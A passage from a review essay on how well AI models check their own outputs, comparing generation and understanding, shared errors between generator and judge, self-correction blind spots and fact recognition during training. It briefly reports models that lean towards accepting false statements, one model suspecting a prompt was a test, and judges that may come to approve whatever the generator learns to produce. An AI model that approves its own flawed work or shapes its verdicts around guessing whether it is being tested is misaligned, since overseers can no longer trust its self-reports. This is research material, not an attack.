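Both studies are now mostly of historical interest as measurements of what models can do, since West and colleagues tested models from 2023 and the strongest models in Jiang and colleagues' paper date from 2024. Later reasoning models write out long chains of steps before giving an answer, and can do the same before judging one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that this helps them detect errors, but mainly on easier problems. Both ordinary and reasoning models accepted right answers more often when the problem was easy, but only the reasoning models also caught more wrong answers on easy problems. A reasoning model's false acceptance rate is therefore likely to be highest on hard problems, where the generator also makes most of its mistakes.

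Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same weakness. The model is a 560-billion-parameter reasoning model that can search the web, write code and use other tools. Its developers observed that even advanced reasoning models that can produce high-quality solutions "often struggle to reliably assess the correctness" of those solutions when they have no reference answer. The report gives no error rates, so this is an informed observation rather than a measurement.

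The same passage calls verification "a comparatively easier task" that usually earns higher rewards in training. The two statements are compatible, since a judge that approves everything gets most verdicts right when most solutions are right. Meituan's training method seems designed to prevent something like this. When the generator stops improving, the model spends a phase judging its own attempts, with an emphasis on hard cases. The effect of the verification reward depends on the quality of the solutions. Meituan reports that this made the model learn faster and generate better solutions. Developers can therefore train against weak self-verification, at least in domains where they have reference answers.

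Theory also gives a reason not to expect generation to stay ahead everywhere. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that learning to separate right from wrong is generally easier than learning the full distribution of the data, which would favour recognition coming first.

### Unified models and their own pictures

Unified models allow a fairer test than Midjourney and CLIP did, because one model does both jobs. Wang and colleagues, who set the duck-and-bird counting task, also gave unified models instructions for editing a picture and had them either describe the result or draw it. Which they did better varied by model. BAGEL was right 59.15% of the time in words and 75.74% in images. OmniGen2 scored 9.58% in words and 55.59% in images, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image also did slightly better in images. Show-o2 did better in words, with 70.22% against 32.98% in images. BAGEL's two abilities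 only partly overlapped, since it got 29% of the edits right only as pictures and 13% only as descriptions.

The gap between generation and understanding also varies with the kind of fact. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Zekas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model OmniGen draws details of objects that it fails to recognise in a photograph, while BAGEL recognises spatial relations that it fails to draw. *GENIUS* (2026) found that understanding was stronger than generation. It turned image-generation tasks into questions about what the tasks required, and models often understood the request but still drew the wrong thing.

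None of these experiments required a model to read a picture it had made. *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an August study first titled *Do You See What You Draw?*, tests this with a loop. A model describes a photograph or diagram in words, draws a new picture from its description, and then answers a question about the original using only the new picture. Each step runs in a separate session, so only the text or image carries over. The table shows the average accuracy of six unified models on four sets of questions. The last column shows how many points a model gained on OCR-VQA, a set of questions about text in images, when a stronger external generator, Qwen-Image-2512, drew the picture.

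| Model | Original images | Own redrawn images | Gain with external generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniWorld-V1 | 73.86% | 44.09% | 38.89 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 58.82% | 44.36% | 21.21 |
| Show-o2-7B | 63.30% | 46.55% | 29.30 |
| Ovis-U1 | 73.05% | 48.67% | 34.85 |
| BAGEL-7B | 74.29% | 52.98% | 13.14 |
| OmniGen2 | 70.17% | 53.43% | 12.12 |

Much of the accuracy lost in the drops of 14 to 30 points seems to have come from bad drawing, because the same models answered many more questions correctly with the external generator (last column). This makes the drops weaker evidence for the view that models cannot understand what they generate. The gains were smaller on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about figures, where they ranged from zero to 13.64 points. Replacing the model that wrote the description changed the scores by no more than about four points in either direction, but the descriptions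 could still have been incomplete. OmniGen2 answered 79.39% of the OCR-VQA questions correctly from the original images, 60.05% from its own descriptions and 56.59% from its redrawn images, so most of its loss on this set came before it drew anything.

The scoring also makes the loop a poor measure of self-verification, because the correct answer always comes from the original image. If a model redraws a book cover with a garbled title and then reads that title accurately, it gets the question wrong. A model that judged the picture well would notice that the title was wrong, but it would still lose the point for reading it accurately.

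Other work suggests that poor drawing is only part of the problem. *MentisOculi* (2026) tested models on multi-step visual puzzles that they could draw intermediate pictures to help solve. Errors in the drawings built up from step to step, but the models also failed to benefit when the researchers gave them correct pictures. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (November 2026) found that generated pictures lowered accuracy in most of the settings tested, and that on one benchmark a crop of the original image led to better answers than a generated one.

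Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models are unusually bad or good at reading their own pictures. They paired models of similar ability and had each answer questions about its own redrawn images and its partner's. On OmniGen2's images, for example, OmniGen2 scored 73.74% and Janus-Pro 70.68%. On Janus-Pro's images, OmniGen2 scored 73.00% and Janus-Pro 67.17%. In all three pairs, the model that was better at reading the original images was also better at reading both sets of redrawn ones. General skill at reading images explains these scores better than any special difficulty with a model's own work. But the questions were about what the pictures contained. A model could read its own picture as well as its partner does and still be too ready to agree that the picture matches the prompt.

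## The view that a checker repeats its own generator's errors

Both views so far concern how well a model understands. A third view is that a judge's overall skill matters less than whether it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose a unified model's weights lead it to treat two overlapping kites as one. Asked for three kites, it may draw four, two of them overlapping, and then count three when it checks. Such a model could do well on a general counting test and still approve most of its own bad pictures, because the pictures it draws wrong are the ones it misreads.

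To see how much this matters, let *s* be the share of the generator's errors that the judge shares and always accepts, and let *d* be the share of the other errors that it detects. The false acceptance rate is then

a = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)

A better judge detects more of the errors it doesn't share with the generator (*d*), but the fraction of wrong outputs it accepts (*a*) can't fall below the fraction of the generator's errors it shares (*s*). If a generator is right 60% of the time, and a judge with no shared errors accepts 90% of right outputs and detects 90% of wrong ones, the accepted outputs are right 93.1% of the time, a verifier gain of 33.1 points. If the judge instead shares 60% of the generator's errors and detects 90% of the rest, the gain is 7.8 points, and detecting all the other errors would raise it only to 9.2.

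Asking the same judge again doesn't solve the problem. Out of 100 wrong outputs, the first check would catch 36 and the second about 4 more, because 60 of the remaining 64 are shared errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) extends this point to chains of checks in general, where the errors that survive one check are the ones later checks are most likely to miss. Voting has the same weakness. In a simulation in *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026), a single check had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong outputs) of 66.1%, and a majority vote of five independent checks reached 77.1%. When many of the errors had a common cause but the individual error rate stayed the same, the vote reached 71.2%, and 64.9% in the worst case. The simulation assumes the correlations, so it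 can't show how strong they are in real models.

Most of the evidence on real models comes from text. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) recounts the early findings. (This is not the Song who defined the generation-verification gap.) In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues that year found no earlier work in which prompted models had corrected themselves using only their own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction. A model might fail because it judges all answers poorly or only its own, and these results don't show which. To find out, researchers have to compare how a model treats its own answers with how it treats someone else's.

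### Models that judge themselves and one another

Lu and colleagues made this comparison in a study of 37 open models and nine benchmarks, which include Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, and factual questions. Most of the comparisons between solvers and judges use the 21 models that had been through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and, in some cases, to reason. Each judge received a problem and an answer, reasoned in writing, and then judged the answer correct or incorrect.

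Lu and colleagues found that the verifier gain was smallest when a model judged itself, larger when it judged another model of the same family, and largest when it judged a model of a different family. They counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, so even a modest difference between solver and judge seems to help.

Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate judges overall, but not of their own answers. They accepted a larger share of the wrong answers produced by themselves or by models in their family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. They also gained no more than weaker solvers did from checking their own answers.

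Some of the trend with strength would appear even if no judge favoured its own answers. When a strong model checks itself, all the wrong answers come from problems that were too hard for a strong model, whereas many of the wrong answers it checks from other families come from weaker models on easier problems, where errors are easier to catch. A strong solver also leaves less room for improvement. The overall ranking of the three settings is less vulnerable to these effects, because all three include both strong and weak solvers.

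In a second analysis, which bears more directly on the cause, Lu and colleagues turned written solutions into vectors and measured the average similarity between two models' solutions. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and the verifier gain was lower. A different measure of similarity gave a similar result. The shared-error view predicts these results, but models that write alike may also have similar ability, so the analysis doesn't fully isolate shared errors.

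Training models to reason seems to strengthen the effect. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, post-training made the models much better at solving problems. When they checked their own answers, it reduced false rejections but raised false acceptances enough to lower the verifier gain. Their gains from judging other families' answers rose. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found something similar for correction, where weaker models fixed their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper's hypothesis is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix.

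Gains also varied by task. They were higher in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions of fact, although self-checks added little on any of them. Lu and colleagues point out that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as stating it. If a model has learned the wrong capital for a country, it will use the same wrong fact to write the answer and to check it.

### Checks that happen before the answer

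Strong reasoning models may also gain little from checking their finished answers because they already check their work while producing them. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These last two, the older families, were also the ones that gained something from checking themselves. This could explain why *Mind the Gap*, which studied older models without post-training, found that the gain from self-verification grew with training compute.

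If this explanation is right, a small verifier gain is not a sign of poor judgment. A model that finds and fixes half its mistakes before it answers has used self-verification well, but the verifier gain doesn't include those corrections because it is measured from the finished answer.

The evidence that earlier checks explain the small gain is thin, because it comes from only four model families and a model can write "let me check" without checking anything. Shared errors could also contribute, since the mistakes that survive a model's first check are the ones it is most likely to miss again. If the solver could not check as it went, a separate check should become much more useful if earlier checks explain the small gain, but not if shared errors do. A unified model that draws an image directly from a prompt has made no written check of it, so a separate check may help it more than it helps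 a reasoning model.

### Errors that a model fixes only in someone else's text

Comparing a model's answers with other models' answers always leaves some doubt about whether the two sets were equally hard to judge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, avoids this by using the same error twice and changing only where it appears. In one version, a user asks for 1 + 1, the model's reply already states that the answer is 3, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies to it. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

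blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means the model recovers equally well in both cases, and 1 means it never recovers from the error in its own reply.

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted mistake in the reasoning, and 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes that language models made themselves. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows the models' average accuracy and what happened when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

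| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In its own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word gives no information about the problem and doesn't change the weights, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors. The commercial model Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot, at 41.4%.

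Tsui traces the blind spot to ordinary post-training data, which consists mostly of polished answers. In most of the datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "however". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on just 5,306 examples of this kind cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. In this respect they are better at self-correction than the results of Lu and colleagues might suggest, because they correct themselves before they finish.

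In a second experiment, Tsui examined two small models and found a direction in their internal vectors that separates errors in the model's reply from errors in the user's message. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's vectors towards the user's side raised its accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. "Wait" barely moved the vectors along this direction, so it seems to work in a different way.

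How well a model checks its own output may therefore depend on where that output appears in the conversation. Han and colleagues show a unified model its own picture and ask a new question about it, which is closer to the condition where Tsui's models did well, while a system that draws, comments and redraws in one continuous output is closer to the condition where they did badly. Tsui tested only text, so whether the same holds for images is an open question.

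### Unused ability and missing ability

The 64.5% is a ratio between two conditions, and the models being tested did not make the errors themselves. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* incorrectly describes it as the share of self-generated errors that survive a self-check. The figure also does not mean that models could catch about two thirds of the errors they miss if someone drew out the ability.

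Tsui also tested natural errors and got a very different result. He gave three small models wrong answers that they had produced and left uncorrected, but presented the answers as the user's. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This is a minimum for the unused ability, since relabelling an error is only one way to draw it out. In the roughly nine in ten cases where relabelling made no difference, the model either didn't know enough to correct the answer or made the same mistake again. So while the blind spot is mostly unused ability when someone else has planted the error, missing ability and shared mistakes may well be the larger part of the problem when the error is the model's own, at least in models of this size.

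The results for "Wait" are also limited because every item in the benchmark contains an error. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a model rejects correct answers, and a model that doubted everything would do well on it.

Training models on planted errors may not teach them to correct their own either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. The models hardly improved, even on simple tasks, because their own errors differed from the planted ones. Sometimes a model detected its error and then repeated it in the correction. Tsui's training examples may have been more useful because they came from a reasoning model, but Tsui measured the 76.0% reduction on errors that the trained model had not made itself.

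*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested how well five small models notice their own natural errors on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions. Each model's answer was the option with the highest average probability per token (a word or part of a word). The same model then judged whether that answer was correct, and the probability it gave to "True" was used as its confidence. The table shows how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. It compares this self-check with two scores that need no second pass: the average probability used to choose the answer, and the total probability of the whole option.

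| Model and questions | Average probability | Self-check | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.5% | 88.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 59.3% | 66.7% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 56.2% | 36.3% | 50.3% |

The self-check worked well for Qwen2.5-7B on science questions and much less well on misconceptions. TinyLlama was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This fits the idea that a self-check can catch a slip but not a false belief, because the belief also guides the check. Phalod offers a similar interpretation but cautions that the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

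The way the models answered may also partly explain the good result on ARC-Challenge. Qwen2.5-7B did not write an answer, and the option with the highest average probability may not be the one it would have chosen if asked. If so, some of the "errors" came from the scoring rule rather than the model's beliefs, which would make them easy for the model to reject. The self-check would then be working because the judge and the generator were wrong about different things, an explanation consistent with the shared-error view.

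### A fresh session or another model

If a model judges its own text too leniently, one easy remedy is to start a new conversation and show it only the finished text. Song tested this in a March 2026 study. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song had five faults planted in each. The same model then reviewed the pieces three times under each of four conditions: in the original conversation, for a second time in that conversation, in a new session with the original request, and in a new session with only the text.

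In October, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added reviews of the same pieces by three models from other developers. The table gives the results from both studies. "Reports that match" is the share of reported faults that were planted, "Faults found" is the share of planted faults the reviewer reported, and F1 combines the two. A reviewer received no credit for reporting a real fault that nobody had planted.

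| Reviewer | Reports that match | Faults found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with the request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| Same model, fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same model, original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Same model, fresh session, with the request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
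| Same model, second review in original session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review there. The first version of the March study had reported a significant advantage over a single review. Song later found that most of the findings in one run of original-session reviews appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and excluded the run because it might not be real model output. The advantage over a single review is significant only if that run is included.

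The best second model, GPT-5.4, scored 32.3% against 28.6% for the fresh-session self-review, and this difference was not significant either. Thirty pieces were too few to separate the two, so the result doesn't show that they are equally good. Using a different model was not enough by itself to improve the score, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than the original model did in its first review.

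The reviewers did find partly different faults. Song pooled the faults from pairs of reviews and measured the share that both reviews found. This share was 52.2% on average for two fresh-session Claude reviews, 46.1% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 36.5% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was 59.9% for Claude in the original session and Claude in a fresh one, so changing the session made little difference to which faults Claude found.

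This made a mixed pair more useful than two reviews by Claude. In the first run, one fresh-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted faults, while two by Claude found 42.7%, a significant difference. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many faults as the mixed pair, 76 against 82, on the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible. The benefit may therefore have come as much from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer as from its being a different model.

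Changing the model doesn't make errors independent either. Claude found 56 of the 150 faults in that run and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their successes had been independent, they would have found about 96 different faults between them, but they found 85. Some faults were probably hard for any reviewer to find. Song also cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger and more accurate models were more strongly correlated. An external judge can therefore share many of the generator's mistakes.

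Both of Song's studies test the effect of a shared conversation better than they test shared errors. The planted faults were not Claude's own mistakes, so it had no particular reason to hold the false beliefs behind them. A second model might have a larger advantage on natural errors, which come from the generator's own false beliefs.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views are easiest to tell apart by what they predict.

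| Question | Understanding is ahead | Generation is ahead | Errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which ability leads? | Understanding, so the model can see most of its own faults | Generation, so choosing among its own near misses is close to guessing | Either; overall skill doesn't decide whether checking helps |
| Does the judge do worse on its own errors than on equally difficult errors by others? | No | Not necessarily, since near misses are hard whoever made them | Yes |
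| Does training on self-judgment help by outside measures? | Yes, nearly as much as training with an external judge | Only slightly, because the filter is weak | Only for errors that the judge doesn't share |
| Does the judge survive training? | Yes, and it may improve | Perhaps, if training also rewards correct judgments | Not reliably, since it may come to accept whatever the generator learns to make |

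Different rows could favour different views, and so could different kinds of fault, as Janus-Pro's verdicts on colour and counting suggest.

The second question is the most direct test of shared errors, and it can't be answered from a model's scores on separate tests of generation and understanding. One model has to judge two sets of equally faulty images, its own and another model's, so that we can compare how often it wrongly accepts each. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in which models read each other's redrawn pictures, but they did not ask whether the pictures matched a request.

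The model's own scores don't help with the two questions about training, because those scores also rise when the judge becomes more lenient. Answering the questions requires an external judge for the images and a fixed set of images with known faults for testing the model's judgment before and after training.

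## Which ability a model learns first, and whether it carries over

The experiments so far tested finished models. Another way to compare the three views is to follow a model through training and check whether it can recognise a right answer before it can produce one, and whether practice at one ability improves the other. If recognition comes first, a model may be able to use its own judgments to improve its answers. If practice doesn't carry over, training a model to generate better answers won't improve its judgment unless developers train that too.

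### Three kinds of gap

*The Future of Facts*, published in May 2026, traces both abilities through training. It first separates three kinds of task that researchers often group together when they say checking is easier than producing.

A factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition. Someone may be unable to name the capital of Australia but agree at once that it is Canberra. A computational gap exists when finding an answer takes more work than checking it, as in Sudoku. An aesthetic gap is the difference between appreciating something and being able to make it. The paper studies facts because researchers can score them objectively and trace them to particular training sentences. Researchers can also score computation, but a model's skill at it seems to come from examples scattered throughout its training data. Aesthetic judgments are hard to score.

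The paper uses this division to explain why its results differ from those of the Generative AI Paradox, which covered other kinds of task. Checking a picture can involve all three, since a model needs stored knowledge to tell whether a flower is a carnation, a procedure to tell whether there are nine kites, and taste to tell whether the composition works. Its understanding half could therefore be ahead of its generating half on the flower but no better on the kites.

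### Recognition before recall

Nobody outside a model's developers can tell how often a real fact appeared in its training data, so the paper uses invented facts. In one, a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The 150 facts cover subjects such as politics, medicine and religion, and each appears in ten differently worded sentences. The researchers trained eight open models on these sentences. The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters, and two come from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families.

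After each pass through the data, they tested recall by asking for the cure. They tested recognition by proposing a cure and asking both whether it was correct and whether it was incorrect, so a model that agreed with everything would be right only half the time.

In every model, recognition developed before recall. At some stages, recognition was well above chance while recall was near zero. More training usually closed this gap, and sooner in the larger models, but Phi-4 Mini still had a gap at the end. It was not possible to tell when the gap opened or closed from the training loss, the error measure that developers normally watch.

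Recognition also lasted longer than recall. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia, recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition fell more slowly and then levelled off. Recognition declined least in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

The results were different when the researchers changed a fact. They replaced the original answer with a new one in all ten sentences and continued training. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one, which the paper calls a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences never said that the old answer was wrong, and real reports of a change often don't either. A test of recall would miss this problem, because the model seems up to date until someone asks it to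 judge the old answer.

One reason for caution is that the recognition test may have been easy. The appendix describes wrong statements that attach an invented answer to a real question, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model can reject this from what it knows about malaria, and it can accept the true statement because it has seen the two odd names together, so it doesn't have to tell Hoibalbali from another invented drug. The results for updated facts fit this explanation, since the old and new pairings were both familiar.

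Recognising a fact early is also of limited use for self-verification, because the judge can't choose Hoibalbali until the generator produces it at least occasionally. The paper defines a separate score for models that check their own answers, but its experiments use answers supplied from outside.

### Commercial models and the tendency to say yes

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families, which newer models have since replaced. They chose three kinds of fact from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. They asked each model to recall a fact, to judge a true statement of it, and to judge a false one with slightly altered numbers.

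The models generally recalled and recognised recent, well-covered facts, and did badly at both tasks on the most obscure ones. Between these extremes, they recognised many older or more obscure facts that they couldn't recall. For example, GPT 5.4 recalled 50% of the scores of games from around 2013, but accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. If its verdicts were independent, and it judged the true score and a false score for the same game separately, it would accept only the true one about 70% of the time, only the false one about 2% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases.

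Averages over all three kinds of fact are less favourable. The table gives the results for five of the six models. In the last two columns, the first number is for low reasoning effort and the second is for medium. These settings control how much reasoning a model writes before it answers.

| Model | Facts recalled, low effort | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 18% → 10% | 36% → 39% |
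| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 29% → 9% | 46% → 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 18% → 14% | 17% → 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 11% → 10% | 25% → 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35% | 22% → 37% | 44% → 37% |

At low effort, GPT 5.4 accepted false statements twice as often as it rejected true ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such bias towards accepting statements, but the two smaller Gemini models did. Google made them by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Distillation seems to preserve the ability to accept true statements better than the ability to reject false ones.

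More reasoning made the GPT models more likely to accept both true and false statements. For GPT 5.4 mini, false rejections fell by 20 points and false acceptances rose by 11. This would barely change the quality of the answers that passed a filter. If half of the proposed answers were right, about 61% of those GPT 5.4 mini accepted would be right at either level of effort, and about 70% for GPT 5.4. Recall hardly changed in any model. Reasoning can help a model calculate an answer, but it can't supply an arbitrary fact that the model never learned.

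GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also often refused to recall old lottery numbers, but no model refused to judge a statement. One model accepted a set of numbers from 2002 because, it reasoned, statements in such prompts are usually accurate. In another answer, a model suspected that the numbers were made up as a test. These verdicts depend on guesses about the questioner, and a model checking its own picture could similarly guess why someone is asking.

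A second model would catch only some of these mistakes. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same false statements more often than they would have if their errors were independent: 1.4 times as often for lottery numbers, 2.3 times for basketball scores and 3.3 times for share prices. This may be partly because old and obscure facts are hard for every model.

The paper also tested the models on the Billboard Hot 100, a chart of popular songs that changes every week. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the given position a few weeks earlier or later, especially when the gap was only one week. This resembles the confusion over updated facts and is another case in which near misses were harder to reject.

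### How the gap varies with task and scale

In December 2024, Song and colleagues had already measured how much a model gains by filtering its own answers, which is closer to self-verification. Their study is now a dated guide to what models can do. They tested models without post-training from the Llama 2 to 3.1, Qwen 1.5 to 2.5 and Yi 1.5 families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once.

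Filtering made almost no difference on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The Qwen2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters answered 14%, 29% and 41% of the questions correctly, and keeping only the answers they rated highly changed these figures by less than a point. Song and colleagues' explanation is that checking a fact draws on the same knowledge as stating it, and Lu and colleagues later gave the same explanation for their own factual questions.

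This seems to contradict the finding that recognition comes first. *The Future of Facts* suggests that the models had seen these facts often enough for recall to catch up. That is hard to reconcile with a model that got 59% of the questions wrong, unless it had learned each fact either thoroughly or not at all. A simpler explanation is that the two studies measure different things. A fact that a model recognises but never recalls counts as a success for recognition in *The Future of Facts*, but adds nothing in the test by Song and colleagues, because all 128 answers are wrong. Those answers are also the model's own guesses, which are presumably more plausible to it than a basketball score altered by a researcher.

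On school and competition mathematics problems, by contrast, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap (the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement) grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

This growth also depended on how the model gave its verdict. It appeared when the model wrote out its reasoning and then scored the answer from 1 to 10, but some medium-sized models gained nothing from a simpler method that used the probability they gave to the word "Correct". Even the better method had a bias, since every model gave 10 more often than any other score. The methods often disagreed, so combining them helped. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, each of three methods alone improved accuracy by 2.1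 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three improved it by 3.7.

Song and colleagues then paired different generators and judges. The gain increased with the size of the judge and decreased with the size of the generator, as the generator's remaining mistakes became harder to detect. When a model checks itself, it is both generator and judge, so whether the gain increases with the model's size depends on which ability improves faster. In these early models, judging seems to have improved faster than generation on mathematics. Lu and colleagues later found no such advantage for stronger solvers among post-trained models.

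Only the largest models benefited from filtering on Sudoku, although the task should favour the judge even more. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters solved about 2% or fewer and gained nothing from filtering. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. Checking a solution is simple for a model that can follow the rules reliably, but the smaller models evidently couldn't. A task can therefore be easier to check than to solve in principle, but not for a particular model.

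The advantage also faded when Song and colleagues used it for training. They trained Qwen1.5 models on the mathematics answers that the models had accepted, then repeated the process. Within two or three rounds, filtering barely improved accuracy at any model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models had become more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, perhaps because they had converged on wrong answers to some problems.

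In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the filtering could explain, because they had also learned to put their answers in the required format. Comparing a model's scores before and after such training can therefore overstate how much its judgment contributed.

### Whether practice at one ability improves the other

A model may learn recognition before generation, yet its recognition may not improve when its generation does. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training on mathematics. Generation training rewarded a model when its answer matched a reference answer. Checking training rewarded it for correctly judging one of its own solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch. The table shows how accurately three versions of Qwen2.5 then judged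 another model's solutions.

| Model | Before training | After generation training | After checking training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% |

Training models only to check also made them good at solving. On six mathematics benchmarks, they averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, in order of size, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the models trained to solve. They also wrote less, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens.

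Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to check answers improves a model's solving, but not the reverse. The evidence for this is strong only in the smaller models. Training to solve didn't improve the smallest model's checking and made the middle model's worse, but it helped the largest model's almost as much as training to check did. The advantage of training to check shrank from 16.4 points in the smallest model to 10.5 in the middle one and 0.7 in the largest. The claim is therefore weakest for the most capable model, though three models from one family can't establish a trend with size.

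It is also unclear how much the smallest model learned from generation training. The main comparison of solving scores leaves out the untrained models, but a separate test includes them, using a majority vote over 32 answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the smallest model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after generation training and 55.2% after checking training. Voting can hide gains in the accuracy of single answers, but if generation training barely improved the model's solving, there was little improvement to carry over to its checking.

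To judge a mathematical solution, a model often has to work through at least part of the problem, so training it to check solutions also gives it practice at solving. But it can learn to solve problems without ever judging a solution. This difference would explain the asymmetry for mathematics. There is less reason to expect the same asymmetry for images, because a model can practise answering "yes" or "no" without drawing anything.

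Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to self-verification, in which the smallest model judged its own 32 answers and these verdicts were combined with the majority vote. For the untrained and generation-trained versions, the effect of adding the verdicts ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 3.6 across four benchmarks. For the version trained to check, the verdicts improved the vote by 1.2 points on MATH500 and 1.4 on a set of olympiad problems, and did not lower it on the other two.

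Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best. It raised the average solving score to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, which is consistent with Meituan's experience with a far larger model. In both cases, though, reference answers determined which verdicts earned a reward, so the results don't show that the models could have learned to judge their own work from their own verdicts.

### What reaches the generating half

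A language model expresses both recall and recognition in words, but in a unified model, what the understanding half has learned has to affect the images the model generates. Niu and colleagues tested whether this happens by teaching unified models about ten invented people, including Kaelorix, a blond boy whose favourite fruit is strawberries. They trained each model's understanding half on 40 text questions and answers per person, until it answered every question about that person's traits correctly. Then they asked the model to draw things such as Kaelorix's favourite fruit.

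The models mostly failed, with Janus-Pro getting 4% of the pictures right, BAGEL 6%, Qwen-Image 8% and Blip3o 16%. These scores are consistent with only 50 pictures per model. If so, Janus-Pro and Blip3o differ by six pictures, which is weak evidence of which design is best. The low scores of all four are more informative. Sharing weights does not guarantee that knowledge carries over from answering questions to drawing. Janus-Pro uses the same language model for both tasks, so the new knowledge was in weights it also used to draw, but it still mostly failed to draw what it knew.

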